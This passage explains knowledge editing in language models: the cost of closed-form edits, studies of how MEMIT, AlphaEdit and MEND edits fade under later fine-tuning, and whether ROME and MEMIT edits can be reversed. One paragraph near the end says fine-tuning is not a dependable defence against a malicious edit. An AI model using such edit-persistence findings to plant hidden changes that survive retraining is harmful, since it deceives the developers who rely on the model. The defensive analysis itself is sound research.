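Solving for the weights of one layer of Llama 3 takes a few trillion arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds, and one calculation covers all the facts in a batch. Editing one fact at a time repeats the calculation for every fact unless the program updates an earlier solution.

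Retrieval avoids all three steps, since adding a fact only requires storing its text, but it requires a lookup for every question. Fine-tuning needs neither $C$ nor separate target vectors, and it was much faster than MEMIT for 10,000 facts. A closed-form edit is therefore most attractive when a developer has few facts to change, has already computed $C$, and expects the model to answer very many questions.

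### Whether edits survive later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model again after correcting it, for example to adapt it to a new task. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested whether edits survive this in 254 combinations of model, dataset, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The later training used commonsense reasoning questions or HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and did not target the edited facts.

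The table shows efficacy for 1,000 ZsRE edits before and after training on the commonsense questions with DoRA, a variant of LoRA.

| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.9% → 45.2% | 93.1% → 55.1% | 66.6% → 48.9% |
| GPT-J | 99.1% → 85.3% | 99.3% → 81.7% | 68.3% → 49.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% → 46.0% | 93.2% → 51.5% | 71.2% → 53.0% |

MEMIT lost between 10% and 42% of its efficacy, AlphaEdit between 18% and 45%, and MEND about a quarter on every model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits are consistently more fragile than MEMIT's. The difference was large in Llama 2, but the two methods lost almost the same share in GPT-2 XL.

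The effects of fine-tuning all the weights varied widely between models. It barely changed either method's efficacy in GPT-J, but AlphaEdit's fell to about 24% in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. In Llama 2, AlphaEdit's efficacy after this training was between 22% and 24% whether the model had received 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits. Such similar scores suggest that little of the edits remained and that the model scored no higher than it would have without them.

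After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, LoRA training lowered efficacy by 30.1 percentage points on ZsRE but only 4.8 on CounterFact. The drop on CounterFact was probably smaller because its scoring rule is easier to pass.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is vulnerable because it stores edits in directions that ordinary inputs hardly use. Changes there don't affect the training loss, they argue, so fine-tuning can overwrite the edits freely. But a direction that doesn't affect the loss also gives training no reason to change it. For a key $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix has the form $g x^T$. Its effect along a direction $u$ is

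$$(g x^T)u = g\,(x^T u),$$

which is zero if $x$ has no component along $u$. Plain gradient descent would therefore leave the edit's weights in that direction intact. LoRA is different because it starts from random input directions, so it can disturb directions that the training data never use.

Changes elsewhere in the network are another likely cause. An edit works only if the subject still produces nearly the same key and later layers still respond to the new value in the same way. The study's results support this explanation, since training only the unedited layers left the edited weights unchanged but removed more edits than training all the layers.

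These experiments do not show whether ordinary facts would have faded as much. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that knowledge the model had before editing remained relatively stable across four kinds of later training, while edited facts were much more vulnerable. ROME and MEMIT had the lowest retention on three of the four kinds, and MEMIT, which wrote ten facts at a time, retained less than ROME.

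A developer who fine-tunes an edited model should therefore test the edits again and probably redo some of them. Fine-tuning might also help to remove a malicious edit, but it is not a dependable defence, since many edits survived in most of these experiments. Training only the edited layers removed edits more effectively but modestly reduced performance on the new task. It also requires knowing which layers someone edited.

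### Undoing an edit

A developer who has kept the original weights can undo an edit exactly by restoring them. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, tested whether a second edit can undo the first without that copy. They edited a fact from CounterFact, used the same method to edit it back, and measured whether the model again preferred the original answer.

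| Model and method | Original answer preferred after reversal | Same, reworded prompts | Locality, after edit → after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 99.9% | 96.1% | 75.6% → 78.4% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 97.9% | 79.0% → 83.9% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 98.9% | 96.2% | 77.0% → 78.4% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.7% | 98.3% | 81.3% → 83.5% |

The original answer nearly always came back, but that doesn't mean the model returned to its original state. ROME's formula shows what remains. Suppose that both edits use the same key $k$, and let $a^T = k^T C^{-1}/(k^T C^{-1}k)$. The first edit changes the value at $k$ from $Wk$ to a new target $v_1$, and the reversal changes it from $v_1$ to another target, $v_2$. The total change is

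$$(v_1 - Wk)\,a^T + (v_2 - v_1)\,a^T = (v_2 - Wk)\,a^T.$$

The first target cancels out, leaving the same weights as a single edit of the original model towards the answer it already gave. These match the original weights only if $v_2 = Wk$. The search instead optimises for a vector that makes the old answer almost certain, so reversal can give a fact a higher probability than it had before any edit.

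Fine-tuning shows the same overshoot more clearly. Locality was only 10.2% after a single fine-tuning edit to GPT-J, but 99.3% after the reversal. Unedited GPT-J scored only 83.5% on neighbouring subjects in the MEMIT experiments, so 99.3% is unlikely to be a return to normal, although Caddeo and colleagues read it as a realignment with the original fact. CounterFact's neighbours share the edited subject's original answer, so pushing the model towards that answer for one subject probably pushed it towards the same answer for the neighbours.

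The study's statistical tests can't show how completely the model recovered on facts, because they compare the reversed model with the edited one, not with the original. The perplexity measurements, which include the original model, show almost no change in a typical case. However, four of the 1,000 ROME edits to each model caused collapse, and reversing them did not repair the damage.

Caddeo and colleagues suggest that these four failures are related to geographical relations, since the facts concerned twin cities and locations. The known fault in ROME's original code is a simpler explanation, because each subject ("Chicago", "Arthur", "Moscow" and "Bay") was a single word at the start of its prompt, like "China" in the earlier example. MEMIT caused no collapses.

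*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a weight update can reveal which subject was edited, so even a successful edit does not amount to deletion.
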